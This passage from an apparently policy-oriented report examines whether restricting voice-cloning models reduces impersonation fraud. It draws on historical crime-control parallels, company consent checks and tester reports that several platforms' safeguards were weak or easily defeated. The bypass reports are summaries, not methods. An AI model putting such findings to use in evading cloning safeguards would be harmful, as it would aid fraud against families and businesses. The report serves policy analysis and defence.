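A would be the frauds committed with the restricted model. B would be the frauds committed through the most likely substitutes, including other cloning services, open-weight models and callers who use no software. C would be frauds that follow the same general trends but that blocked gangs are unlikely to take up. Fake online shops might work, because they don't use a gang's callers.

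As an example, take the invented figures from the earlier calculation and suppose that the 5,000 denied attempts were all the attempts made with one company's model, that B includes every other impersonation fraud, and that C does not change. Suppose also that victims lose $15,000 when the fraudster uses a cloned voice and $5,000 otherwise.

| What is counted | A before and after | B before and after | Quotient |
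|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5,000 → 0 | 95,000 → 99,500 | −0.90 |
| Successful frauds | 100 → 0 | 1,180 → 1,258 | −0.78 |
| Money lost | $1.5 million → 0 | $6.9 million → $7.89 million | −0.66 |

The same restriction looks nearly useless if the evaluator counts attempts and moderately useful if they count money lost. The result also depends on what B includes. If B included only frauds with cloned voices from other sources, successful frauds in B would rise from 100 to 160, for a quotient of −0.60. The evaluator would conclude that the restriction had prevented 40 frauds when it had prevented only 22, because they would miss the 18 victims who lost money to callers who no longer used a clone.

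In practice, an evaluator would struggle to see any of this. A count of 1,180 frauds can easily change by 50 from year to year by chance, and real fraud figures also change as banks, phone companies and gangs change what they do. An increase of 78 might go unnoticed, even though it represents more than three-quarters of the blocked frauds. The figures for A are no easier to obtain, because victims don't know which program made the voice they heard. The company would have to trace recordings back to its own customers.

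A company could create its own control group by introducing consent checks one language at a time, in random order. If it introduced them for everybody on the same day, there would be no comparable group of potential victims outside the measure. If the checks covered Korean speech in January and Polish speech in July, frauds against Polish speakers could serve as the control for six months. Movement of fraud from one group to the other would be limited, because a gang of Korean callers can't simply start phoning Polish families.

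## What happened when other tools of crime were controlled?

Until a company runs such a trial, the best guide is what happened when governments, banks and police took other tools away from criminals or made them less useful. Before-and-after figures exist for car locks, payment chips, controls on drug ingredients and raids on websites that sell cyberattacks. Action against the equipment used for scam calls is a closer parallel to impersonation fraud, but there is much less evidence on it.

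### Steering locks

A steering column lock stops the wheel from turning once the driver takes out the key, so a thief who starts the engine still can't steer. West Germany made anti-theft devices compulsory in 1961, and its manufacturers chose steering locks. From that July, every new car and every new motorcycle that could reach 25 km/h needed one, and owners of older vehicles had a year to comply. In Britain, the Home Office negotiated a voluntary agreement with the car industry that put locks on all new cars from January 1971 but did not cover older cars or motorcycles.

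Home Office researchers then looked for the effect in London police records and reported the results in *Crime as Opportunity* (1976). For 1969 and 1973, they took the last 20 cars recorded as stolen and the last 20 taken without permission in each of 23 police divisions, and worked out each car's age from its number plate. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the sample in 1969 but only 5.1% in 1973, although their share of the cars on the road had grown slightly. A new car's risk of theft fell to about a third of what it had been, while an older car's risk nearly doubled. Thieves had not simply lost interest in new vehicles, since the share of new ones among stolen commercial vehicles and motorcycles, which had no comparable requirement, rose from 19% to 22.5%.

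Some thieves evidently moved to older cars, but we can't tell how many. Vehicle thefts in London were about 80% higher in 1974 than in 1970. Even if every thief stopped by the locks had taken an older car instead, the total would only have stayed level, so something else was also pushing thefts up, and it would have raised the risk to older cars with or without the locks. The researchers attributed only part of the increase to displacement.

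For West Germany they reported a much better result, a 62% fall in car thefts between 1960 and 1963, which they credited to every car having a steering lock. The figure was wrong because, as Webb (1994) explained in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, the German statistics included motorcycles before 1963 but not afterwards. Thefts of all motor vehicles, counted the same way in both years, fell by 20%, and by 1970 they were back to their old level.

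But the number of vehicles was growing fast. Thefts per vehicle fell for six years and then held steady through the 1970s, while the rate for cars and other four-wheeled vehicles kept falling. Complete coverage did help, though its immediate effect on cars is unknown. The Home Office calculated that German drivers paid about £70 for each theft prevented. That figure assumed thefts would otherwise have continued at the 1960 rate, so it probably contains the same error and understates the cost.

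German thieves could also steal mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70% of the country's vehicle thefts by 1980. Steering locks did little to protect them, because handlebars give a thief more leverage than a steering wheel does, and a thief can lift the front wheel and push the machine away. The slowest mopeds weren't required to have a lock. After Germany made riders wear helmets, thefts of two-wheelers dropped sharply, and car theft did not rise in response.

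In London, thefts of two-wheelers also fell in the year after Britain's helmet law took effect in June 1973, from 5,280 to 3,997, while thefts of other motor vehicles rose by 35%. A few thieves may have switched to cars, but the Home Office researchers thought others had given up because a rider without a helmet was now conspicuous.

In Britain the benefit of the locks came slowly, as older cars were scrapped. The Home Office expected 81% of London's cars to have one by 1980. During the 1980s, thefts of vehicles in England and Wales rose only from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles, while thefts from inside vehicles doubled from 154 to 319. Some of that second increase could be displacement, but Webb also points to the spread of car radios and to victims reporting more of these thefts. A growing share of stolen cars were never recovered, which suggests that the locks had deterred joyriders more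 than professionals.

Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, found that electronic immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, also took years to have their full effect. In the seven countries they studied, immobilisers took 8 to 14 years to reach half of all vehicles. Thefts then fell by 34% to 46% over the next five years.

Immobilisers explain only part of the fall in vehicle theft, however. In England and Wales, thefts began falling in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had them. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall to the devices. Some of the remaining thieves turned to more serious crimes, burgling houses or robbing drivers for their keys.

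By the time of that study, thieves could buy equipment that defeated immobilisers, but few seemed to be using it. Perhaps the price and the need to plan ahead put off opportunists, or perhaps there were fewer would-be thieves. Morgan and colleagues worried most that word might not have spread yet. Open-weight voice models raise the same uncertainty. Anyone can download one, but we can't assume that every fraudster has the knowledge or patience to do it.

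A rule requiring locks on new cars eventually covers nearly all cars, because the older ones without locks are scrapped. But downloaded models don't wear out and can be copied, so a rule covering only new models would leave the old ones in circulation indefinitely. It would begin to work like the British rule on locks only if people came to expect much better fakes and the old models stopped fooling them.

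### Chips in payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds data that a criminal can copy onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to copy, and when a shop also asks for a personal identification number (PIN), a thief with a stolen card can't just sign for a purchase. Chip and PIN became mandatory in Britain in 2005.

The table shows losses on British cards, in millions of pounds. The figures up to 2008 come from the payments industry body APACS, as published by Electronic Payments International. The 2012 figures come from *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

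| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 42.1 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 |
| New cards intercepted in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Card details used online, by phone or by mail | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 245.8 |
| Cards obtained or taken over with a false identity | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 32.1 |
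| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 388.0 |

The PIN made stolen cards much less useful. By 2008, losses on cards intercepted in the post had fallen by 86%, and losses on lost or stolen cards had halved. Neither rose much afterwards.

Counterfeiting took longer to control. Losses fell at first, then rose by 72% between 2006 and 2008, because criminals copied the stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries that had not yet adopted chips. The lasting fall began in 2009, and the industry attributed it to the spread of chip terminals abroad. By 2012 counterfeit losses were three-quarters lower than in 2008.

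Fraud without the physical card more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, which looks like a large-scale change of method, though some of the increase would probably have happened without chips. Criminals could use a stolen card number in an online shop with some personal details, so they no longer had to make a card. But APACS calculated that online sales grew by 524% between 2001 and 2008, while losses on remote purchases grew by 243%, so fraud per pound spent remotely had probably fallen.

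Whether chip and PIN appears to have reduced UK card fraud depends on the end year chosen. Compared with 2004, total losses were 15% lower in 2006, 21% higher in 2008 and 23% lower in 2012. They were lowest in 2011, at about £341 million, according to Finextra's *UK card fraud losses fall to 11 year low*. Someone evaluating the scheme over only three years would have reached the wrong conclusion about counterfeiting.

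The later improvement may also partly reflect how losses were counted. Remote losses fell after banks began asking online shoppers for a password, but around that time some banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for purchases confirmed with the password. As the Light Blue Touchpaper post points out, the industry's totals include losses borne by banks and shops but not those that banks refused to refund.

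The United States adopted chips later. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) uses data from the card networks to compare 2015 with 2016. Between those years, chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of the value of in-person card payments. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The Federal Reserve (2018) reported that counterfeit card fraud alone fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion.

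Total card fraud therefore rose by $400 million, but spending rose too, and fraud per dollar spent hardly changed. The published rates allow a closer estimate of how much was displaced:

- If in-person fraud had stayed at its 2015 rate of 12.17 cents per $100, it would have been about $3.79 billion in 2016. It was about $0.88 billion less than that.
- Remote payments grew by about 11%. If remote fraud had grown in proportion, it would have reached about $3.77 billion. It was about $0.80 billion more than that.

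On these assumptions, the extra remote fraud offset about 90% of the reduction in shop fraud. That is probably close to the worst case, because remote fraud might have been growing anyway and one year is a short time. Even so, the American figures are hard to reconcile with the view that displacement is usually minor.

Remote fraud has remained a problem in both countries. According to Computer Weekly, it cost Britain £423.5 million in 2025, which is more than in 2008 before adjusting for inflation. American debit card fraud losses, including those on in-person payments, rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023 among the card issuers covered by Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025).

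A gang that loses access to a voice model is much like a counterfeiter facing a chip reader, because it still has what it needs for a slightly different crime. However, banks had an advantage that voice companies lack: their terminals could reject any card without a valid chip, whoever made it. A voice company can check only the people who come to it for a clone, and clones made elsewhere will reach the victim unchecked.

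### Chemicals for making methamphetamine

Methamphetamine producers need particular chemicals, and American governments have repeatedly tried to cut off the supply. The largest interruption came in mid-1995. *The War on Drugs*, a 2009 paper by the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, studied its effects in California. The drug's price tripled, and its average purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and drug treatment admissions fell by 35%.

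Few controls on a criminal tool have had such a large effect so quickly, but the effect didn't last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. The shortage reduced the drug's harm to users, and arrests for serious methamphetamine offences halved for a time, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

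James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu examined hospital admissions in western states and found that federal rules interrupted the rise in admissions when they targeted chemicals used by large-scale producers. A rule aimed at the products that small-scale producers used made little difference. A few large producers presumably bought in quantities that were hard to replace, while small ones could get what they needed from many places.

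Drug producers need new chemicals for every batch, so a shortage hurts them within weeks. Fraudsters who rely on an online voice service are in a similar position, because they need the company's computers each time they clone a new voice. But once a gang has an open-weight model on its own computer, it never has to return to a supplier, so later restrictions on supply can't stop it from using the model.

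Price also matters less for voice tools than for drugs. Some users buy less methamphetamine when its price triples, but a fraudster who hopes to collect $15,000 from one family would hardly notice if a voice subscription went from $20 to $60 a month.

### Websites that sell cyberattacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month to people with no technical skill, often teenagers who want to knock an opponent off an online game. Like commercial voice services, booters let customers use a powerful tool without understanding it. Police have raided booters often enough for researchers to compare the results.

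*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of arrests, court cases and website seizures on booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The data came from decoy computers that appear open to misuse in these attacks and record the intended victims, and from the attack totals that booters publish to impress customers. The statistical model allowed for long-term growth in attacks and for seasonal patterns such as school holidays.

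| Event | Attacks compared with the expected number | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man involved in the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other police actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
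| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the drops first and then matched them to events, which makes coincidental matches more likely. But differences between countries support the connection. The December 2018 operation cut attacks on American targets by about half but had no clear effect in France, which has its own French-language booters. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

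The forum closure affected attacks for longer than any of the other events did, although it took no booter offline. It removed the place where sellers advertised and customers compared them. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members, but it closed in 2018, and later imitations failed. For a customer with no technical skill, finding a trustworthy seller can be harder than paying for an attack.

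In December 2018 the FBI operation closed two of the three largest booters. The third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market, and one of the closed sites returned in March under a similar name. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, independently checked the effect using traffic data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one service soon reopened at a new web address.

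Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022. They seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in operation, and set up fake booters that warned visitors they were breaking the law. In May 2023 they seized 11 more addresses, nine of them belonging to booters that had returned after the first operation. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked both rounds using decoy computers, records from a network security company, the booters' own totals and visits to the seized pages.

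After the first round, attacks fell by 20% to 40%, depending on the source, but they recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall was probably seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The second round had no clear effect on attacks, and all 11 booters returned. Their operators had learned to prepare, and the median time between registering a new address and getting the site running dropped from eight hours to two.

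A 30% reduction lasting six weeks amounts to about 3.5% of a year's attacks, if attacks are otherwise spread evenly over the year. That is a small effect for an operation involving police in several countries.

But visits to the returning sites stayed 80% to 90% lower than before the seizures, and 23 of the 48 booters in the first round never reopened. Attacks recovered anyway, so other booters or other methods must have made up the difference. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both rounds.

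About a quarter of visitors to the seized sites went to more than one of them, so at least some already knew where else to look. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of the study, the researchers set the more modest goal of making booters niche services for committed criminals and ending teenagers' casual use of them, and say "that alone would be a win".

Reducing demand seems to have worked better for a while. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that told people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets continued to rise. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Most people who search for a booter are probably not committed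 criminals, whereas a similar warning is unlikely to surprise a gang that already robs people by phone.

Small obstacles also drove away many of booters' customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, they began accepting Bitcoin, which was slightly more awkward to use. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a large booter, which found that only 11% of customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The other 89% may have gone to a different booter, and vDOS probably stayed profitable without them.

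The release of Mirai's code is the closest equivalent to the release of an open-weight model. Mirai is software that takes over internet-connected devices and uses them for attacks. In September 2016, one of its creators published the code on a hacking forum, apparently because he feared arrest. Three weeks later, someone used Mirai to attack Dyn, a company that provides internet infrastructure, and knocked Twitter, Netflix and Reddit offline for many users. Courts later sentenced Mirai's creators, but police had no way to recall the code. Attacks fell by 40% around the time of one of the sentences, in October 2018. Most of the attacks in the data use a different technique from Mirai's, so publicity or other police actions in that period probably explain the fall.

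Restricting a voice model would have one advantage over a police raid. The company would check its customers every day and have no reason to help the people it turned away, whereas the operator of a raided site can open another that evening. Rejected customers could still go to other companies, though, and the companies with the fewest checks might gain the most, as the surviving booter did in 2018.

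### Spoofed numbers and SIM farms

The website iSpoof let paying customers choose the number that appeared on a victim's phone, so a fraudster's call could seem to come from the victim's bank. Police from several countries shut it down in November 2022. London's Metropolitan Police estimated that iSpoof's customers had made about 10 million fraudulent calls in the year to August 2022, including about 3.5 million in Britain. About 350,000 of the British calls lasted more than a minute, and these reached about 200,000 people.

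Victims had reported losing about £48 million, or roughly £10,000 each, which suggests about 4,800 reports. That is 2.4% of the people who stayed on the line for more than a minute, and about 0.14% of all the British calls. The figures may not cover exactly the same period, and many victims don't report fraud. Still, the fraud could make money even though almost every call failed, so a tool that keeps a few more people on the line could be valuable to fraudsters.

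These numbers describe how fraudsters used iSpoof, but not how many frauds its closure prevented. To estimate that, we would need to know whether its tens of thousands of customers found another spoofing service, called without a false number or stopped. Police also arrested more than 100 people in Britain, including the site's operator, who later received a prison sentence of more than 13 years. Any benefit would therefore come from removing some offenders as well as the tool, whereas a company that closes a fraudster's account removes only the tool.

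The British government has also targeted SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards so that one person can send thousands of scam texts or call from many numbers. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed to make it an offence to possess or supply one without a legitimate reason. The ban applies to everyone in the country, so it has wider coverage than closing a single website.

Fraudsters abroad can still use SIM farms despite the British ban, and those in Britain can send messages through internet apps instead. A fall in scam texts would also be hard to attribute to the ban, because British phone networks and banks were changing their defences in the same years.

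Police can find SIM farms in raids and customs officers can stop them at borders, whereas a copied voice model fits on a memory stick and looks like any other large file. A similar ban on voice models would reach shops and online services that sell them openly, but would be far harder to enforce against private copies.

### Coverage, substitutes and rebuilding

Three features help explain why some of these controls lasted longer than others.

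| Control | Was coverage complete? | What was the nearest substitute? | Could offenders restore the supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering locks, West Germany | Yes for cars | Mopeds and motorcycles | No, the locks stayed on the cars |
| Steering locks, Britain | No, new cars only | Older cars | No, unlocked cars were gradually scrapped |
| Chip cards | Not until other countries adopted chip terminals | Stolen card details used remotely | Not for counterfeits once few terminals relied on the stripe |
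| Methamphetamine chemicals | No, mainly large suppliers | Chemicals from other suppliers | Yes, within months |
| Booters, 2022 to 2023 | No, about half of the sites at first | Another booter | Yes, often within a day or two |
| iSpoof | No, one website | Another spoofing service or an ordinary call | Probably, but no count is available |

The share of targets protected mattered most when the unprotected ones suited offenders just as well. A British joyrider in 1973 could take a car without a lock from the next street and get the same ride, so protecting 37% of cars moved some thefts without visibly reducing the total. A fraudster who meets a consent check at one voice service can likewise switch to an equally good service without one, and with less effort.

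When a control has no gaps, the amount of crime that remains depends on the closest substitute. In West Germany, many thieves who couldn't steal a car apparently stole a moped instead, which was slower and worth less. Chips eventually made counterfeiting British cards much less profitable, but criminals kept using stolen card numbers online. Even a perfect restriction on voice models would leave the frauds that don't need a cloned voice, as in the earlier calculation.

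How long any benefit lasts depends partly on how quickly suppliers can rebuild. Booter operators could return within hours at a new web address, while drug producers took months to find new suppliers. An open-weight voice model requires no rebuilding, because the people who want it already have it or can download it from someone who does. The share of blocked fraudsters who find another source (s in the calculation) could therefore be high from the first day, without a shortage like the one in 1995.

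On all three features, restricting a few commercial voice models looks weaker than steering locks or chips and closer to the booter seizures. If the hypothetical restriction in the second section worked for only six weeks a year, it would prevent two or three frauds instead of 22. Police also had an advantage with the booter sites because they closed them to everyone, whereas a voice company has to keep serving its honest customers while it looks for dishonest ones.

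In some cases, small obstacles put off a surprising number of people with little commitment to crime. Steering locks seem to have discouraged joyriders more than professional thieves, about half of the seized booters never reopened, and most of vDOS's PayPal customers did not switch to Bitcoin. Even incomplete restrictions could prevent a useful amount of the fraud committed with cloned voices if casual offenders account for much of it, but if organised gangs account for most of it, the American card figures are probably the better guide.

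## How are voice and video models restricted, and what stays freely available?

Some companies have never let the public use their best voice model, while others have required customers to do little more than tick a box. These restrictions affect only the people who encounter them, and anyone can download a free voice-cloning model and run it at home without becoming a customer.

### What companies demand

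The strictest policy is not to release a model. Microsoft took this approach with VALL-E 2, a 2024 model that can imitate a speaker from a recording of a few seconds. Microsoft's web page *VALL-E Family* reports that the model's speech scored better than genuine recordings for accuracy, naturalness and likeness to the speaker on two standard test sets. Microsoft has no plans to put the model into a product or release it to the public. It says that any such model in general use should come with a way for speakers to approve the use of their voices and with software to detect fake speech.

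OpenAI released Voice Engine, a similar model that needs 15 seconds of speech, more slowly and only in part. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates the first version to late 2022. In September 2023 the model began to power ChatGPT's spoken replies, and in November developers could use it through six preset voices that OpenAI had made with professional actors. In March 2024 OpenAI let a small group of partners create new voices. They had to get each speaker's explicit approval and tell listeners that the speech was artificial, while OpenAI watermarked the output and monitored its use. The partners included HeyGen, a video company, and Livox, which makes a communication app, according to TechYes' *Openai voice generation ai model*.

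When OpenAI replaced Voice Engine with newer models, it again gave developers only preset voices at first, The Decoder reported. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to cloning in December 2025, three years after the first version, but still only for "eligible customers" who went through OpenAI's sales team.

The same limit applied in October 2026. An approved customer sends a voice sample of up to 60 seconds and a recording of the same person reading a fixed consent sentence, which is available in 16 languages. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the request fails if the wording changes at all, and the system rejects a sample from a different speaker. Each organisation can have at most 20 cloned voices.

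Any developer can now create a new OpenAI voice from a written description, without any recording. OpenAI's rules forbid asking for a named person's voice, but a caller who claims to be from a bank or a tax office doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular. The voice company ElevenLabs also offers thousands of ready-made voices. Limits on cloning do little to prevent frauds in which the victim has never heard the real person speak.

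Microsoft sells voice cloning through its Azure cloud service as a product called personal voice. Customers must apply, and Microsoft has to approve both the customer and the intended use. The speaker records a statement acknowledging that this customer will create and use the voice, and Microsoft compares the statement with the voice sample to check that they come from the same person. For one of the uses Microsoft permitted at launch, the customer had to control what the voice said, and nobody could publish or share the audio outside the customer's application. Even a fraudster who was approved under false pretenses would have little use for a voice on those terms.

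Microsoft places similar restrictions on custom video avatars, which are artificial presenters modelled on real people. Customers need approval and must supply consent footage or photographs. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, approval usually takes one to two weeks. That delay is minor for a company planning a training video but would be inconvenient for a fraud gang that expects to lose accounts regularly.

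ElevenLabs sells cloning directly to the public and relies more on automated checks than on approving customers one by one. It put cloning behind a paywall in early 2023, after people used its tool to make celebrities appear to say offensive things. The company said that requiring payment "won't always prevent abuse" but would make users less anonymous, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*.

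By 2026 ElevenLabs had added several more safeguards, which it described in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). One screens uploaded samples against "No Go Voices", a protected group that includes politicians and celebrities. Automated systems look for scams and other banned content and can block some of it before the model generates any speech. ElevenLabs can also trace audio to the account that made it, and anyone can use its free classifier to check whether a clip came from its service.

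Blocking famous voices protects voters and fans more than parents, whose children's voices aren't on any company's blocklist. Arup's finance chief probably wouldn't have been on one either. Voice CAPTCHA matters most for impersonation fraud. It compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the customer reading a newly generated script. If ElevenLabs applied it to every clone, customers could copy only their own voices. The company doesn't specify how widely it uses the check, and an earlier ElevenLabs page mentioned "technological verification" only for its Professional Voice Cloning tool.

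Tracing helps only after the event. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. Pindrop, an audio security company, cleaned up a recording, and ElevenLabs' classifier rated it an 84% match with ElevenLabs' own technology. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), but the calls had already gone out. The consultant behind them later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine. Fraudsters who expect to be traced and prosecuted may choose another tool or give up on cloning, though a gang in another country has less to fear.

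### What testers found

Outsiders have repeatedly found that checks on ordinary customers are weaker than these descriptions suggest. In June 2024 the news organisation Proof examined eight popular voice-cloning platforms and concluded that most made little or no attempt to confirm the speaker's consent. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress cites that test in letters to voice companies.

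In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning. They asked only for the self-declaration described earlier. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers easily defeated that check. Only Descript had what NBC Miami called a somewhat effective safeguard, which required the speaker to record a specific statement of consent.

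A company can check that a speaker has consented without checking who its customer is. Claburn reported in The Register that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address. Descript checked speakers best, but it knew very little about its customers. If someone got past its consent check to commit fraud, the account records might not help police identify the fraudster.

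The next published test covered only Speechify. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, worked with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles on a complaint to federal and state regulators. Their *Draft Complaint* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) describes opening accounts with only an email address and cloning voices on a plan advertised at $19 a month but billed annually. Speechify now asked customers to read a script as well as tick a box, but the testers found the new step ineffective and cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure. Speechify also blocked none of the messages they tried from well-known scams, including one from a grandchild begging for bail money.

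These allegations concern one company, so they can't show whether the industry has improved. ElevenLabs seems to have moved further than Speechify, from a tick box in the 2025 test to live voice comparison in its own 2026 description.

The companies hold better evidence. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED (*Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation*, Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams and how it stopped them from coming back. She also asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had detected, and how many it had caught before the clone was made. The answers would come close to showing how often the restriction works. ElevenLabs' account of its safeguards three months later contains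 no such figures.

### What happened to VibeVoice

A company that sells access to a model can tighten its checks at any time, but restricting a model people have already downloaded is much harder, as Microsoft found in 2025. On 25 August it released VibeVoice-TTS, a text-to-speech model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation with up to four speakers. Anyone could download the code and trained parameters. On 5 September, Microsoft removed the text-to-speech code because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to *VibeVoice* (2025), which does not say what they had done.

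Someone uploaded a copy of the largest version of VibeVoice the day before Microsoft withdrew it, according to *vibevoice-models*, a collection of VibeVoice files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The uploader didn't need permission because Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute it.

The withdrawal was partial. In July 2026 Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offered VibeVoice-1.5B, a smaller speech model from the same family. Researchers were also still using VibeVoice. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which tests how voice-cloning models perform under realistic conditions, includes it among its 18 main models.

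Microsoft released the next version, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, on 3 December 2025 without the component that turns a recording into the numerical description the model needs to speak in a particular voice. It supplied ready-made voices instead, and Microsoft (2025) told users who wanted a different voice to contact the team. Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* also describes an audible announcement that the speech is AI-generated and an inaudible watermark that lets other people check where a recording came from. A watermark like this can identify the program that made a recording, but not the person who ran it.

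The December release is a useful compromise because it gave developers a free speech model that responds in about a third of a second without giving fraudsters a convenient new cloning tool. But the safeguard applied only to the new product, as Britain's rule on steering locks did, and the August version remained in circulation.

### How good are the free models?

VibeVoice was one of many free cloning models, so the eleven days mattered less than they would have if it had been the only one. Jin and colleagues tested others, including F5-TTS, CosyVoice 2, Fish Speech, Spark-TTS, OpenVoice, Higgs Audio and Qwen3-TTS.

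Microsoft's figures for VibeVoice-Realtime allow a rough comparison with models that companies have not released. The table shows results on one set of English test sentences. The error rate is the share of words that speech-recognition software got wrong when transcribing the generated speech. Similarity is a software measure of how closely the generated voice matches the original speaker's, and higher is better.

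| Model | Can the public download it? | Word error rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-TTS (ByteDance) | No | 2.25% | 0.762 |
| MaskGCT | Yes | 2.62% | 0.714 |
| CosyVoice 2 | Yes | 2.57% | 0.652 |
| VibeVoice-Realtime | Yes, without the cloning component | 2.05% | 0.633 |
| Spark-TTS | Yes | 1.98% | 0.584 |
| FireRedTTS | Yes | 3.82% | 0.460 |

ByteDance's private model matched the speaker best, but MaskGCT was not far behind, and two of the downloadable models were easier to understand. On a second test set, the small VibeVoice model had a lower error rate than VALL-E 2 (2.00% against 2.40%) and a higher similarity score (0.695 against 0.643). Microsoft was still withholding VALL-E 2 at that point, after its own tests had rated it better than genuine recordings. On these scores, withholding the model delayed public access to its level of capability by about a year and a half.

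None of these scores comes from a blind test in which listeners compared free and commercial clones. Such a test would be better evidence, because software can rate two voices as similar when the speaker's mother would hear the difference at once. The test sentences are also short, clear and calm, unlike the speech in a fake emergency call.

Jin and colleagues tested the models under conditions closer to a real fraud. They had the models read scripts from a collection of fraudulent robocalls and used another AI model to judge whether the emotion in the voice suited the words. The clones scored lower on the scam scripts than on ordinary sentences, and the scores varied more from one model to another. Speech quality also fell when the researchers simulated a telephone line. These weaknesses would make it harder to fake a sobbing relative. But genuine voices also sound worse over the phone,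 and the average score matters little to a fraudster who can use the best of 18 models.

Voices and faces can also be faked during live conversations. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letters, the security company NCC Group reported in September 2025 that people with limited money and technical skill could assemble the equipment for real-time voice cloning. Deep-Live-Cam, one of the best-known free face-swapping programs, drew wide attention in August 2024 because it could put a different face on live video using a single photograph. A consent rule at Microsoft has no effect on someone running such a program.

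Even if every free model disappeared, a small company could train another. In *Alania-2* (November 2026), Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues describe a Turkish speech model with voice cloning that their company, PatientDesk AI, built for telephone assistants. They used the design of VoxCPM, an existing open model, and trained their own version from scratch on about 18,000 hours of speech, 90% of it generated by a larger VoxCPM model. Training took the equivalent of about 210 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

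That total leaves out the time needed to generate the training speech. One processor produced 83 seconds of audio per second, so the roughly 16,400 hours of synthetic speech would have taken it about 200 more hours. At rental prices of a few dollars an hour, the computing for both steps would cost perhaps one or two thousand dollars, though failed experiments and skilled staff would add much more. PatientDesk AI has not released the trained model, which is weaker at cloning a voice from an English recording. Fraudsters are unlikely to go to this trouble while free models exist. Still, a four-author team can reproduce a capability that a few large companies restrict.

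### Does one more free model matter?

People who defend open release often argue from marginal risk, meaning the harm a released model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They accept that developers can't monitor or recall an openly released model. But they ask anyone who wants restrictions to describe the threat, the risk and defences that already exist without open models, the evidence of added risk, how easily new defences could counter it, and the remaining uncertainties. They found existing research too weak to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

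The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It recommended that the government not restrict the release of model weights for now, but collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The report was about very large models, which the government defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Alania-2 has 488 million, so a rule limited to models that large would have covered neither it nor any version of VibeVoice.

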